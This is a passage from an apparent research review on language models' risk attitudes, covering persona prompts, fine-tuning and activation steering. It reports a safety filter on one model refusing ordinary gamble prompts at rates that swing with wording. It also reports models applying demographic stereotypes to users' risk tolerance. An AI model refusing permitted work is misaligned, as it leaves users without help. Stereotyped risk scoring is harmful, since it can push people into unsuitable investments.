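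In the tests that varied both who received the tokens and what the tokens were worth, there is some sign that the two factors interact. When the tokens were worthless, Opus 5 was 0.37 tokens bolder for another AI than for itself, but the difference disappeared when the tokens stood for GPU cores.

### Claude Opus 5.5's refusals

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest Opus model at the time, but left it out of their analysis because it refused so often. A safety filter returned the refusals without giving a reason. Opus 5.5 refused every time it was asked to choose worthless tokens for itself, and 69% of the time when asked to choose them for a human. It refused up to a third of calls even on some bare gambles. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of almost 36,000 calls on the same prompts.

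The refusals depended strongly on wording. In one task, an AI system chooses between two sets of rules on how many decisions it may make without human review. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the calls when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first, although the decision was the same.

Counting refusals as cautious choices would make the model look extremely risk-averse in one order and barely risk-averse in the other. They are better treated as missing data, but leaving them out does not remove the effect of position. If both orders had the same number of calls, about 90% of the usable answers in this task would come from prompts with the sure option first, so averaging the usable answers from both orders would do little to remove that effect.

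Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend that researchers report the share of invalid answers because it is informative about a model's performance. Four of the 12 published studies they reviewed did so. The share also matters in a study of risk attitudes because an estimate from the remaining answers describes only the questions that the model or its filter let through.

### What coin flips for gains leave out

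Every gamble in these experiments has two equally likely outcomes, so the results cannot show how the models weight probabilities. Opus 5's value of 7.98 tokens for a human fits two explanations equally well: an exponent of 0.75 with undistorted probabilities, or linear value with a weight of 0.40 on the 50% chance. A model that is risk-neutral on coin flips could still overvalue a 5% chance. The coin flips also involve only gains, so they cannot measure loss aversion.

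A harder problem is that choices between gambles also depend on how much each extra unit of the good is worth. If the first extra GPU cores help an AI more than later ones, it should prefer a sure 9 cores to a coin flip for 20 even if it is risk-neutral about its performance. The same holds for a person who needs the first 80 dollars more than the next 80. Mikaelson and colleagues' certainty equivalents therefore combine the value of the good with the attitude to risk. Worthless tokens avoid this problem, but they also give a model nothing to care about, so the obvious choice is to maximise their expected number.

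The caution that Opus 5 and Kimi K3 show on a person's behalf may be risk aversion, or it may be a reasonable view of what money is worth to people. One way to distinguish the two would be to measure how much a model values each sure quantity before offering gambles over it. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar when they estimated utilities for outcomes and then compared them with the utilities of lotteries.

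## Personas and assigned risk profiles

Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for "a human" without describing the person. A persona describes the person and usually includes an instruction to speak or choose as them, for example as a 40-year-old accountant who dislikes speculative investments. Researchers use personas to simulate customers or survey respondents, and developers use them to set how cautious an agent is.

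Persona studies tend to mix up the question of whether a persona changes a model's choices with the question of whether the change matches how real people of that description differ. Comparing prompts can answer the first question, but the second requires data on such people. A model that made every female persona extremely cautious would show a large effect but represent women poorly. Most of the studies below address the second question only by checking whether an effect has the same direction as published findings on people, and those findings disagree. Of the human studies that Jia and colleagues list, two report that gender affects risk attitudes and two found no difference.

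### Four hundred invented investors

Liu and colleagues had a large Qwen model write 400 personas by asking it what kinds of people would ask a given set of financial questions. Half are men and half are women, spread evenly over ages 20 to 60. Each persona is a paragraph about a person's job, hobbies and politics. One is Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and takes an interest in day trading. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then did three tasks:

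- Classify the person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse.
- Acting as the person, split 10 dollars between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and a ten-year US government bond, given their past returns.
- Acting as the person, accept or reject seven sure amounts in place of a gamble. The fitted parameters come from this task.

| Measure | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
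|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Dollars put into shares | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| α | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Age had a similar effect. Llama classified 54% of the personas in their twenties and 72% of those in their fifties as risk-averse, but α differed by no more than 0.01 between the two groups.

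Liu and colleagues count the first two tasks as successes because the differences go in the direction that many human studies report. But Llama's gap of 70 percentage points between men and women in the first task is too large to be believable. About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-averse at low stakes. In a sample like that with equal numbers of men and women, the gap could not exceed 67 points even if every woman were risk-averse.

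It is also unclear whether the models reacted to gender. Qwen wrote the personas, and if it made more of the men day traders and more of the women careful savers, Llama and OLMo may have reacted to those details instead.

For the third task, Liu and colleagues suggest that the models cannot keep applying a description throughout a complex decision. A simpler explanation for OLMo may be the prompt, which stated each gamble's expected value and required exactly one switch from accepting to rejecting. A model that switches near the stated value, whatever description it is given, gets an α and a λ close to 1, as OLMo did. Llama's values are further from 1 and need another explanation.

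These figures come from the first version of the paper, from March 2025. In the published version, from November 2025, Liu and colleagues add a Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers show the degree of risk aversion that suits the persona. They again conclude that models do well on simple tasks and worse on complex ones. The score needs a standard for how cautious each persona should be, but the personas are invented people with no real choices to base that standard on.

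#### Training models to match their personas

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the match with direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse. For a risk-seeking persona, the better answer was a statement such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the worse one expressed caution. The training examples contained no lotteries. They tested with new personas whose descriptions state outright how the person feels about gains and losses.

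The fitted parameters moved in the intended direction for both models, but λ alone is hard to interpret. The formula Liu and colleagues print compares a certainty equivalent in dollars directly with the gamble's value, without converting that value back into dollars. A higher exponent on losses (β) can then offset a lower λ. The last two columns of the table combine λ and β into the fitted size of a 200-dollar loss, λ × 200^β.

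| Model and persona | λ before | λ after | 200-dollar loss, before | 200-dollar loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, risk-seeking | 0.42 | 0.16 | 177 | 112 |
| Llama, risk-averse | 0.32 | 0.55 | 179 | 211 |
| OLMo, risk-seeking | 1.03 | 0.98 | 202 | 202 |
| OLMo, risk-averse | 1.03 | 1.09 | 202 | 201 |

Before training, Llama treated the loss almost identically for both personas, and its λ values were in the wrong order. Training taught it to tell the two apart. OLMo hardly changed, because the changes in its λ and β cancelled out. The exponent on gains moved by less than 0.01 in both models, so even after training, Llama values gains like a risk-seeker when playing someone who avoids all risk. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same. The published version, which also tested putting examples in the prompt, reports an improvement only for the loss-related parameters.

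The training labels are a bigger concern because they came from the classification task, in which both models called at least 90% of the women risk-averse. A model trained on these labels learns to make women sound cautious, regardless of what real women would choose.

### Demographic labels on price lists in 2024

Jia and colleagues added demographic descriptions to the price lists they gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each description gave an age, sex, education level, marital status and type of home area. Drawing these traits at random or in real-world proportions made no significant difference. The results are historical, since all three models are long out of date.

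Having any description at all did make a difference, though the same descriptions affected each model differently. GPT-4 Turbo became much less risk-averse and went from underweighting small probabilities to overweighting them, as people do. Gemini became more risk-averse and more loss-averse, and its probability weighting moved away from the human pattern, from overweighting small probabilities to slightly underweighting them. Claude mainly became less loss-averse.

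The models also responded to different persona details. GPT-4 Turbo was less risk-averse with a female persona than with a male one, whereas human studies that find a gender difference find women more risk-averse. Claude overweighted small probabilities more when its persona was under 25 and was more loss-averse when its persona lived in the countryside. Gemini was more loss-averse with young personas.

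Jia and colleagues also added sexual orientation, disability, race, religion and political affiliation to the personas. They list 16 significant effects, most of them in Claude. Testing 13 such labels on three parameters in three models makes 117 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about six would look significant by chance alone. Some of the 16 are probably real, but it is hard to say which.

### Personality prompts

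Psychologists commonly describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* tests whether prompts that set one of these traits shift GPT-4o's risk attitude as the trait does in people. The prompt lists adjectives at a chosen strength on a nine-point scale. For low conscientiousness, for example, it tells the model to answer as someone very messy, very irresponsible and very careless. The researchers then fitted prospect theory to the certainty equivalents GPT-4o gave for the gambles.

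Without a persona, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral, with every parameter near 1. The table shows how each parameter correlated with the strength of the trait. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, and the last column summarises the human studies the researchers cite.

| Trait | α | β | λ | In people, more of the trait goes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63* | 0.44* | −0.55* | more risk with gains, less with losses |
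| Extraversion | 0.28* | 0.05 | −0.46* | more risk |
| Neuroticism | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.37* | less risk |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.68* | less risk |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.30* | less risk, stronger reactions to losses |

Openness matches the human pattern well for gains. It also matches for losses, since a higher β means less willingness to gamble to avoid a loss. Extraversion matches too, as does neuroticism in its effect on λ.

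The other two traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness, do not match the findings in people. Agreeable people take fewer risks, but a more agreeable GPT-4o was less loss-averse and so more willing to accept gambles that mix gains and losses. This correlation between agreeableness and λ is the strongest in the table. Conscientiousness also lowered λ, although conscientious people react more strongly to losing income. The researchers call openness the most influential trait, which is true for α and β but not for λ.

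These correlations measure how consistently a parameter rises with the trait, not whether the change is as large as in people. GPT-4o did not become risk-seeking with gains or risk-averse with losses at any trait level. Since the model was already near risk-neutral without a persona, most of the openness effect must come from closed-minded personas being more cautious than the default. The boldest persona was only about as risk-tolerant as an expected-value maximiser.

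GPT-4 Turbo gave the opposite result for openness, with α falling as the trait rose. The wording of the prompts explains this. Levels 1 to 3 use adjectives such as "socially conservative", and levels 5 to 9 use their opposites. Within each set, GPT-4 Turbo took more risk at higher levels of openness, as people do, but it responded to words like "very" and "extremely" without placing the opposite adjectives on one scale.

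The version of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* published later in 2025 covers more models. It reports that the advanced models resembled people, weaker ones were inconsistent, and distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, showed no bias.

### Rich and poor at the slot machine

The largest persona effect comes from a simulated casino. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, one of three personas and let it play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds. In each round the model chose a bet or stopped, and a win paid double the stake. One machine had a 50% chance of winning, another had 35%, and the third started at 40% and rose after each loss. The model was not given the odds. Each persona played each machine in 50 sessions, for a total of 6,950 decisions.

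| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve the situation | 37.4 |

The rich and poor personas behaved very differently. The rich one bet only 16 times in 150 sessions. Dubedy's averages imply that the poor one chose to stop in only about five of its 150, so the rest must have continued until the 50-round limit or until the money ran out.

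Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 reproduced prospect theory without being instructed to, because a poor person sees their situation as a loss and gambles to escape it. But the prompt told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, which explains much of the result. Dubedy correctly replies that the prompt did not prescribe details such as sessions 34 times as long, but a model that took its goal literally would still produce a large gap between the personas. The personas also differed in label, balance and goal all at once, so the design cannot separate the effects of each. Giving the rich persona the poor one's goal would have helped to separate them.

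Prospect theory does not clearly predict this pattern either. If the reference point is the money a player has now, each bet is a mixed gamble with equal gains and losses, and a loss-averse player, rich or poor, should refuse it on a fair machine. The poor persona is in the domain of losses only if its reference point is some higher amount, and the prompt does not give one.

Wins and losses had little effect on the choices. The middle persona bet about 30 dollars after two or more wins in a row and about 25 after losses, while the poor persona's bets stayed about the same. The model rated the risk from 0 to 100 each round, and the poor persona's ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with the round number. Dubedy concludes that the model forms its beliefs within a few rounds and then hardly revises them.

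A flat rating is weak evidence for that conclusion. Two of the three machines had constant odds, so a good learner's ratings would also level off, and when the machines are pooled, a rise on one can cancel a fall on another. The ratings of how fair each machine seemed are only slightly stronger evidence. They averaged 60 out of 100 for the 50% machine and 54 for the 35% machine. But a win rate observed over 37 rounds has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so even a careful player could not be sure after one session that the machines' odds differed.

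In this setting, the instruction to take risks affected the model's choices more than the results of its bets did. The best evidence is that the poor persona chose to stop in at most 5 of its 50 sessions on the 35% machine. At the persona's average bet of $6.74, the expected loss on that machine was about $2 per round, enough to use up the starting $50 in about 25 rounds.

### Control, or no attitude of its own

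Developers may welcome a large persona effect because it lets them set an agent's caution with a sentence. The effect can also be read as evidence that models have no risk attitudes. On that reading, the default model is just another persona, and the prompt determines the attitude it shows.

A model that can take on assigned risk attitudes may still have a default of its own, just as a broker who buys speculative shares for one client and bonds for another may still have a firm attitude to her own money. Better tests of a default are whether the model's choices stay the same when nobody assigns a role, and whether the default limits what a role can do. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the choices of several 2026 models barely changed with the wording when no role was assigned. GPT-4o's near-neutral default, or its habit of calculating expected value, apparently set a limit that no personality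 prompt could push it past. GPT-4 Turbo's default was less of a constraint, since almost any demographic description changed its probability weighting. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) mentions another interpretation of such shifts, that prompts bring out decision-making patterns already latent in the model.

Personas give useful control over risk attitudes only if their effect is large and stronger descriptions produce stronger attitudes, in reasonably even steps. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans* (2026) tested five personas written in order of increasing risk-taking and fitted a model of choice to the agents' decisions. Two of the fitted parameters barely responded to the first two personas, peaked at the third and fell again for the risk-seeking ones. This happened with all three sets of persona descriptions tested. The main experiment, which compared pairs of agents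 with 764 people deciding in pairs, used only the third and fourth personas and a separate cautious one.

A persona should also carry over across tasks, but in Liu and colleagues' small models it affected share purchases and not lottery choices. Words such as "cautious" and "aggressive" also don't specify a numerical target, whereas Buchanan and Foster used numerical targets in training. No persona study that fitted prospect theory to a named model used one released in 2026, so it is unclear how the newest and steadiest models respond.

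### When a group label changes the caution

Some personas specify only the group a person belongs to, not their finances or temperament. If that label alone makes a model more cautious, the model is applying a stereotype, which may be false. Claude 3 Opus chose more cautiously when assigned a gay, bisexual or asexual persona, although a human study cited by Jia and colleagues found no significant difference for sexual minorities. They note that the human samples may be unrepresentative. They also note that minority users who describe themselves to a chatbot, hoping it will understand them better, could receive misleading investment advice.

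*Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) compares language models' estimates of users' risk tolerance with scores from a formula. It uses 1,720 user profiles with 16 features each, and the formula counts only relevant features, such as financial stability and investment goals. The study tested GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models. The formula excludes country and gender, but changing them altered every model's estimates, and GPT-4o gave higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. A financial adviser who relied on those scores could put such clients into riskier products than their finances justify. The models were assessing users rather than role-playing them, but a simulated customer would presumably have the same bias.

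A model that reproduced group averages accurately would be useful for simulating a population but much less useful for advising an individual. Suppose that 70% of women and 62% of men are risk-averse. In a simulation, about 70 of every 100 female personas should choose cautiously, and a model that made 95 of them cautious would give the wrong totals. Someone advising one woman would learn almost nothing from these figures, because the two groups differ by only 8 percentage points, and would learn far more by asking her a few questions about her savings and plans.

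## Changing risk attitudes through training and internal activations

A persona changes only a model's instructions, but researchers can also change the model itself, either by training it further or by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it answers. These interventions can help explain the model's choices. A model that refuses a favourable coin flip may have learned caution from human text or from post-training that taught it to avoid harm, or it may have answered without working out the expected value. Its choices look the same in all three cases, but if they shift when a researcher changes one of these factors, that is evidence about the cause.

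### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Developers commonly post-train models to be harmless, helpful and honest. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested whether this also makes a model more cautious with money. They fine-tuned four copies of a version of Mistral, a small open-weight model with little training of this kind. Three copies each learned one trait from a set of about 60 questions, and the fourth learned from all three sets. Each question came with a good answer and a bad one, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb and instructions for building one.

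Ouyang and colleagues then asked each model 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They also asked it 100 times how much of $10 it would invest in an asset with a 50% chance of doubling the investment and a 50% chance of losing all of it, and repeated this question with $100 and $500. The first column leaves out refusals.

| Model | Calls itself risk-loving / neutral / averse (%) | Share invested of $10 | Of $100 | Of $500 |
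|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81 / 4 / 15 | 70% | 54% | 53% |
| Harmless | 0 / 100 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Helpful | 0 / 99 / 1 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Honest | 1 / 66 / 33 | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| All three traits | 0 / 2 / 98 | 18% | 31% | 28% |

The model trained on all three traits invested much less than the original at every amount. The models trained on a single trait differed reliably from the original only at 10 dollars, because the original already invested only about half at the larger amounts.

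The investment question is a poor measure of how risk-averse a model is. The asset gains and loses the same amount with equal probability, so its expected return is zero. Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse chooser should invest nothing, a risk-seeking one should invest everything, and a risk-neutral one is indifferent. The harmless model invested 5 dollars in all 100 answers, which looks like a habit of splitting money in half. Even the most cautious model invested 18%, more than the theory predicts for any risk-averse chooser.

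A second task did offer a higher return for more risk. The models divided money between an S&P 500 fund and US Treasury notes, given the past returns of each. With returns from recessions, the original model put 43% into shares, and the model with all three traits put in 4%. With returns from other periods, the figures were 54% and 35%. The model with all three traits also invested the least when the prompt told it to be risk-loving. The shift towards caution is therefore real in this model and hard to undo with an instruction.

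It is less clear that ethical training caused this caution. Ouyang and colleagues point out that only the harmlessness questions concern danger, and conclude that the caution does not come only from risk-related training material. But training on any one trait raised the model's accuracy on questions about the other two from about 50% to at least 86%, so the three question sets taught overlapping lessons. The study also had no comparison model fine-tuned on an equally small set of unrelated questions, which would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.

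Another of their tests suggests that the model with all three traits may have become noncommittal rather than cautious. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether capital spending would rise or fall, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.124 for the original model and 0.001 for the model with all three traits, about what a model would get by always answering "no change". The three-trait model's scores also did not predict actual spending, although the single-trait models' scores predicted it better than the original model's did.

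### Base and instruction-tuned models on the same lotteries

Comparing a model before and after its developer's own post-training avoids relying on an artificial training set. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, comparing each base model, which has had no post-training, with its instruction-tuned version. It also covers Qwen2.5 Math 7B and a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between thousands of random pairs of lotteries with only gains. The researchers then fitted a range of utility functions to each model's choices and measured how often the best one predicted its choices on new pairs.

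The best function predicted 70% of the choices of the base Llama and 94% of those of the instruction-tuned Llama. For Qwen, the figures were 75% and 83%. For the mathematics model the figure was 74%, and for the distilled reasoning model it was 60%. The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models behave more as if they had a utility function than the other models do.

The Llama result supports this. The curvature fitted to the instruction-tuned version is precise and implies that the model values a coin flip between 100 and 200 dollars at about 123 dollars. The estimate for the base version is compatible with anything from risk neutrality to strong risk aversion, so the base model hardly has a measurable attitude. The Qwen comparison is unreliable because the results table lists identical accuracy for both versions, to two decimal places, on six of the seven utility functions. That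 is very unlikely for two models that chose separately.

A low accuracy may also reflect the fitting procedure. The Epstein-Zin function, which predicted 94% of Llama's choices, was designed for decisions over time. For a single lottery, the researchers' formula reduces to the certainty equivalent under a power utility function, apart from a numerical floor. It therefore ranks any two lotteries in the same order as that power function, yet the power function predicted only 56% of the same choices. This is probably because, with strong curvature, the utilities of amounts in the hundreds differ by only millionths, and the fit began from the assumption that the sensitivity *s* is small. Some other fits predicted about 30% of choices between two options, which is worse than guessing and also suggests that the fit failed.

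The distilled model's low accuracy is weak evidence about reasoning models, because the researchers allowed it only 50 tokens per answer and used examples that taught it to reply with a single letter.

### Prompts, examples and further training

The same study compares three ways of changing a model's risk attitude, the simplest of which is an instruction. The models took a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance from personal-finance research, on which bolder answers score higher. They took it with a plain prompt, with prompts to act as a cautious person such as a retiree, and with prompts to act as a bold person such as an aggressive trader. The last two columns show the plain-prompt scores after the researchers trained the models on lottery choices generated from a risk-averse or a risk-seeking utility function.

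| Model | Cautious prompt | Plain prompt | Bold prompt | After risk-averse training | After risk-seeking training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 26.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 31.1 |
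| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to Llama 8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Switching from a cautious prompt to a bold one moved the instruction-tuned models by 27 to 29 points and the other models by 8 to 20. Instruction tuning evidently makes a model better at adopting an assigned attitude, which is different from giving it an attitude of its own.

Because an instruction to be bold does not specify how bold, the researchers also gave the models up to 40 sample choices in the prompt, made by a target utility function, and told them to follow the same attitude. The models' choices on new lotteries did not match the target more closely as the number of examples grew. The models were small, so larger ones might learn more from the examples.

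Training on such choices worked much better. The researchers used six target functions, including logarithmic utility, a strongly risk-seeking function and prospect theory with an exponent of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and a reference point of 500 dollars. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the target's answer, the models matched the target in 58% to 97% of new choices. After direct preference optimisation, they matched it in 85% to 98%, and they did better than after supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The target functions themselves would match only 94% to nearly 100% of the choices, because the researchers added randomness when generating them.

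These figures do not show that the models learned the target functions, because a simpler rule may give nearly the same answers. The risk-seeking target function values a payoff x at roughly x⁶. With the probabilities in these lotteries, this function always favors the option with the larger top prize if that prize is at least 28% larger than the other option's. A model that learned only to pick the option with the biggest number would therefore match the target most of the time.

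A better test is whether the trained attitude carries over to other tasks, which Buchanan and Foster did not check for their trained Llama model. The evidence from *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* is mixed. Models trained on pairs of lotteries still matched the target in 71% to 94% of choices among four options, where guessing gives 25%. On the 13-question test, risk-seeking training produced scores 4 to 6 points higher than risk-averse training, a much smaller effect than the prompts had. On another questionnaire, Qwen2.5 7B with risk-seeking training became more willing to take financial risks and rated risky activities as less dangerous, but its willingness to take ethical, social, recreational or health risks changed much less.

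Larger models may generalise further. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which the chosen option was always the riskier one. The training examples never named the trait, but the model afterwards described itself as risk-seeking, so it had learned something broader than which option to pick. This gives some support to asking models to classify their own risk attitudes, as Ouyang and colleagues did, although the answers can be only loosely related to choices. Among 30 older models that Ouyang and colleagues also tested, those that called themselves risk-loving invested about 1.55 dollars more out of 10, but this difference explained only 3% of the variation in the amounts.

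### A map of the gambles a model prefers

Training permanently changes many parts of a model. Steering is more targeted. Researchers add a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations (the values it passes from one layer to the next) while it processes a prompt. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for a set of numbers that changes risk-taking in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024. They first measured which gambles the model prefers, without assuming any formula for utility.

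#### The probability triangle

All their gambles pay 0, 50 or 100 dollars and differ only in the probabilities. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, two of them are enough to describe a gamble, and every gamble can be plotted as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one of the three amounts is certain. Economists call this the Marschak–Machina triangle and use it to compare theories of choice.

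To see what expected utility predicts, set the utility of 0 dollars to 0, that of 100 dollars to 1 and that of 50 dollars to m. If p₀ is the probability of winning nothing and p₁₀₀ the probability of winning 100 dollars, the expected utility is

EU = m + (1 − m)·p₁₀₀ − m·p₀

Under expected utility, gambles that a chooser finds equally good lie on parallel straight lines with a slope of m/(1 − m). A risk-neutral chooser has m = 0.5 and accepts a one-point higher chance of winning nothing in exchange for a one-point higher chance of winning 100 dollars. A chooser with square-root utility has m = 0.71 and demands about 2.4 points for the same trade. Under prospect theory, probability weighting makes the slope vary across the triangle, so the lines bend.

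#### Sampling the map

Zhu and colleagues asked the model to choose between two random gambles. They kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a new random one and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. The model never saw its earlier choices. Gambles it prefers stay for more rounds, so its preferences can be estimated from how often the chosen gamble falls in each part of the triangle.

The method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from an unknown distribution. It assumes that each gamble has a strength π and that the model picks gamble X over gamble Y with probability π(X)/(π(X) + π(Y)). If X has a strength of 3 and Y a strength of 1, the model picks X 75% of the time, and in the long run the chain spends three times as many steps at X as at Y. This choice rule is the logit rule with π = e^(sV), so the contour lines of the map connect gambles of equal value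 V and can be compared with the lines each theory predicts.

The map for Gemma 2 9B matched neither expected utility theory nor the 1992 cumulative version of prospect theory. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may need their own descriptive theories. The evidence for this is limited, because they compared the maps by eye and plotted prospect theory with only one set of parameters (α = 0.88, γ = 0.52). They also smoothed the model's map from only 3,000 choices, so chance alone could have bent its contour lines. A formal test would fit both theories to the choices and compare their predictions on new gambles.

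### Finding and adding a direction

Zhu and colleagues then connected the map to the model's activations in three steps:

- They asked the model to describe each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded its activations.
- They used a regression to predict the gamble's height on the map from those activations. The regression coefficients form a direction, with one number for each activation value.
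- They added this direction, multiplied by up to 900, to the activations while the model answered new questions. A positive multiplier was meant to make it more risk-seeking and a negative one more risk-averse.

The new questions were four choices of the kind that reveal the fourfold pattern, such as a choice between an 80% chance of winning $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and the same choice with losses. Adding the direction made the model more likely to choose the gamble, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. A direction based on the model's stated certainty equivalents also worked. A direction based on the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety", which is a more common way to construct one, had little effect on the choices.

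The interventions also affected tasks without gambles. They changed the model's risk ratings for 150 everyday activities and its comments on those activities. With the direction added, the model completed "I think stealing an additional TV cable connection" by calling it a slightly more minor offence than some other types of theft.

The direction may mostly encode how good an offer seems rather than risk preference. The regression predicted the strength of the model's preference for a gamble, and the model probably prefers a 90% chance of 100 dollars much more than a 10% chance, even though both gambles are equally uncertain, with the same standard deviation. Making everything seem better would encourage gambling and also soften judgments of theft. Zhu and colleagues could test this by checking whether the direction also changes the model's choices between sure amounts of different goods.

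The direction might also partly favour the letter A rather than the gamble itself. In the example prompt for the choice test, the gamble is option A, and the paper mentions no version with the letters swapped. The direction worked best near the end of the network, where the model is close to producing its answer. The effect on risk ratings, which involve no letters, is some evidence against this, but it was strongest in earlier layers and so came from a different direction.

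The result also did not replicate in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which always took the gamble in all four choices regardless of steering. Its ratings of everyday activities did change, so steering can change how a model describes risk without changing its choices.

### Fear from a prompt and fear from activations

Tak and colleagues combined steering with a change in how the model answers. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from 2025, can either generate lengthy reasoning before answering or reply directly, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same trained model.

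The model's rate of gambling often hardly changed with the difference in expected value when it replied directly. When it could think first, its choices switched sharply once the gamble became better than the sure amount, and its value curvature and probability weighting were both close to 1. Tak and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the thinking and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B, which are separate models.

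Thinking did not remove every departure from expected value. Qwen3 4B still nearly always preferred an urn with a known 50/50 mix of balls to one with an unknown mix, even though the prompt gave no reason to think the unknown urn was worse.

To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered coin flips with gains G and losses L from 5 to 14 dollars. They fitted the line at which the model accepts half the time:

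G = a + λL

The constant a is an entry fee, an extra gain that the model requires however small the loss is. Most of the formulas fitted in earlier sections lack this term, so their estimates of λ include its effect. For example, a model with λ = 1 and an entry fee of 3 dollars risks 5 dollars only for a gain above 8 dollars, a ratio of 1.6, and 14 dollars only for a gain above 17 dollars, a ratio of about 1.2.

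Without induced fear, Qwen3 had a λ near 1. Tak and colleagues induced fear in two ways. In one, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a frightened person who expects the worst. The model then rejected every coin flip, so they could not estimate λ. The largest gain was 2.8 times the smallest loss, so a λ of 3 or of 30 would have produced the same answers.

In the other, they added a direction associated with fear to the model's activations. The model still accepted some coin flips, but required an entry fee. Tak and colleagues read this as higher sensitivity to losses, in line with a human study in which fear raised λ. An entry fee is better evidence of a general reluctance to gamble, because it moves the whole line up, while λ is the line's slope. The results also varied between models, and in Olmo 3 7B it was mainly the prompt that raised the entry fee.

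The models' reasoning text helps explain the difference between the two methods. With the prompt, Qwen3 8B wrote that the user wanted it to act frightened and worked out what a frightened person would choose. This resembles the persona experiments, and the exaggerated effect may reflect the model's idea of how fear works. With the fear direction, the reasoning itself sounded frightened and included phrases such as "I'm shaking".

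Strong steering can also confuse a model. In one example at a strength of 100, Qwen3 8B lost track of the question and began considering which option was worse. The main experiments used a strength of about 35, but even moderate steering slightly reduced how often the models' choices satisfied the axioms of expected utility. Some of the apparent caution may therefore come from confusion.

### What the interventions say about origin

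The clearest causal evidence comes from turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, which moves its choices close to expected-value maximization without changing the trained model. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' comparison of reasoning and conversational models, and suggests that working through the problem affects choices more than any stored risk attitude does. If so, training a model to reason before answering would make it look more risk-neutral even if its immediate preferences stayed the same.

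Ouyang and colleagues found that a small amount of ethical training can make a small model much more cautious, which fits the conjecture by Bini and colleagues that post-training produces human-like preferences. But Mikaelson and colleagues reported that OpenAI's models moved towards risk neutrality between 2025 and 2026, although companies train their commercial models extensively on human values. Either the effect does not occur with larger models and better training data, or other changes outweigh it. Newer models' greater caution at high stakes might be a remnant of the effect, but no experiment described here tests that.

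Risk attitudes that originate in text prediction are the hardest to study because a base model often does not treat a question as something to answer. The base Llama's irregular choices may reflect this rather than the lack of a risk attitude. Marks and Vollberg's study found asymmetries in how a much larger base Llama rated gains and losses, so some asymmetries do exist before post-training.

Apart from GPT-4o, the models trained or steered in these experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, and none is from 2026. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not give outsiders for their leading models.

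Even in small models, successful steering shows only that a direction can change choices, not that the model normally uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to remove the direction from the activations and check whether the unsteered risk attitude disappears. They could also measure whether natural variation along the direction predicts which gambles the model accepts. To find out when in training the attitude arises, they would need to give the same lotteries to saved copies of one model from every stage. Ge and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3's post-training stages used too few gambles for this.

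## From lotteries to described decisions and repeated bets

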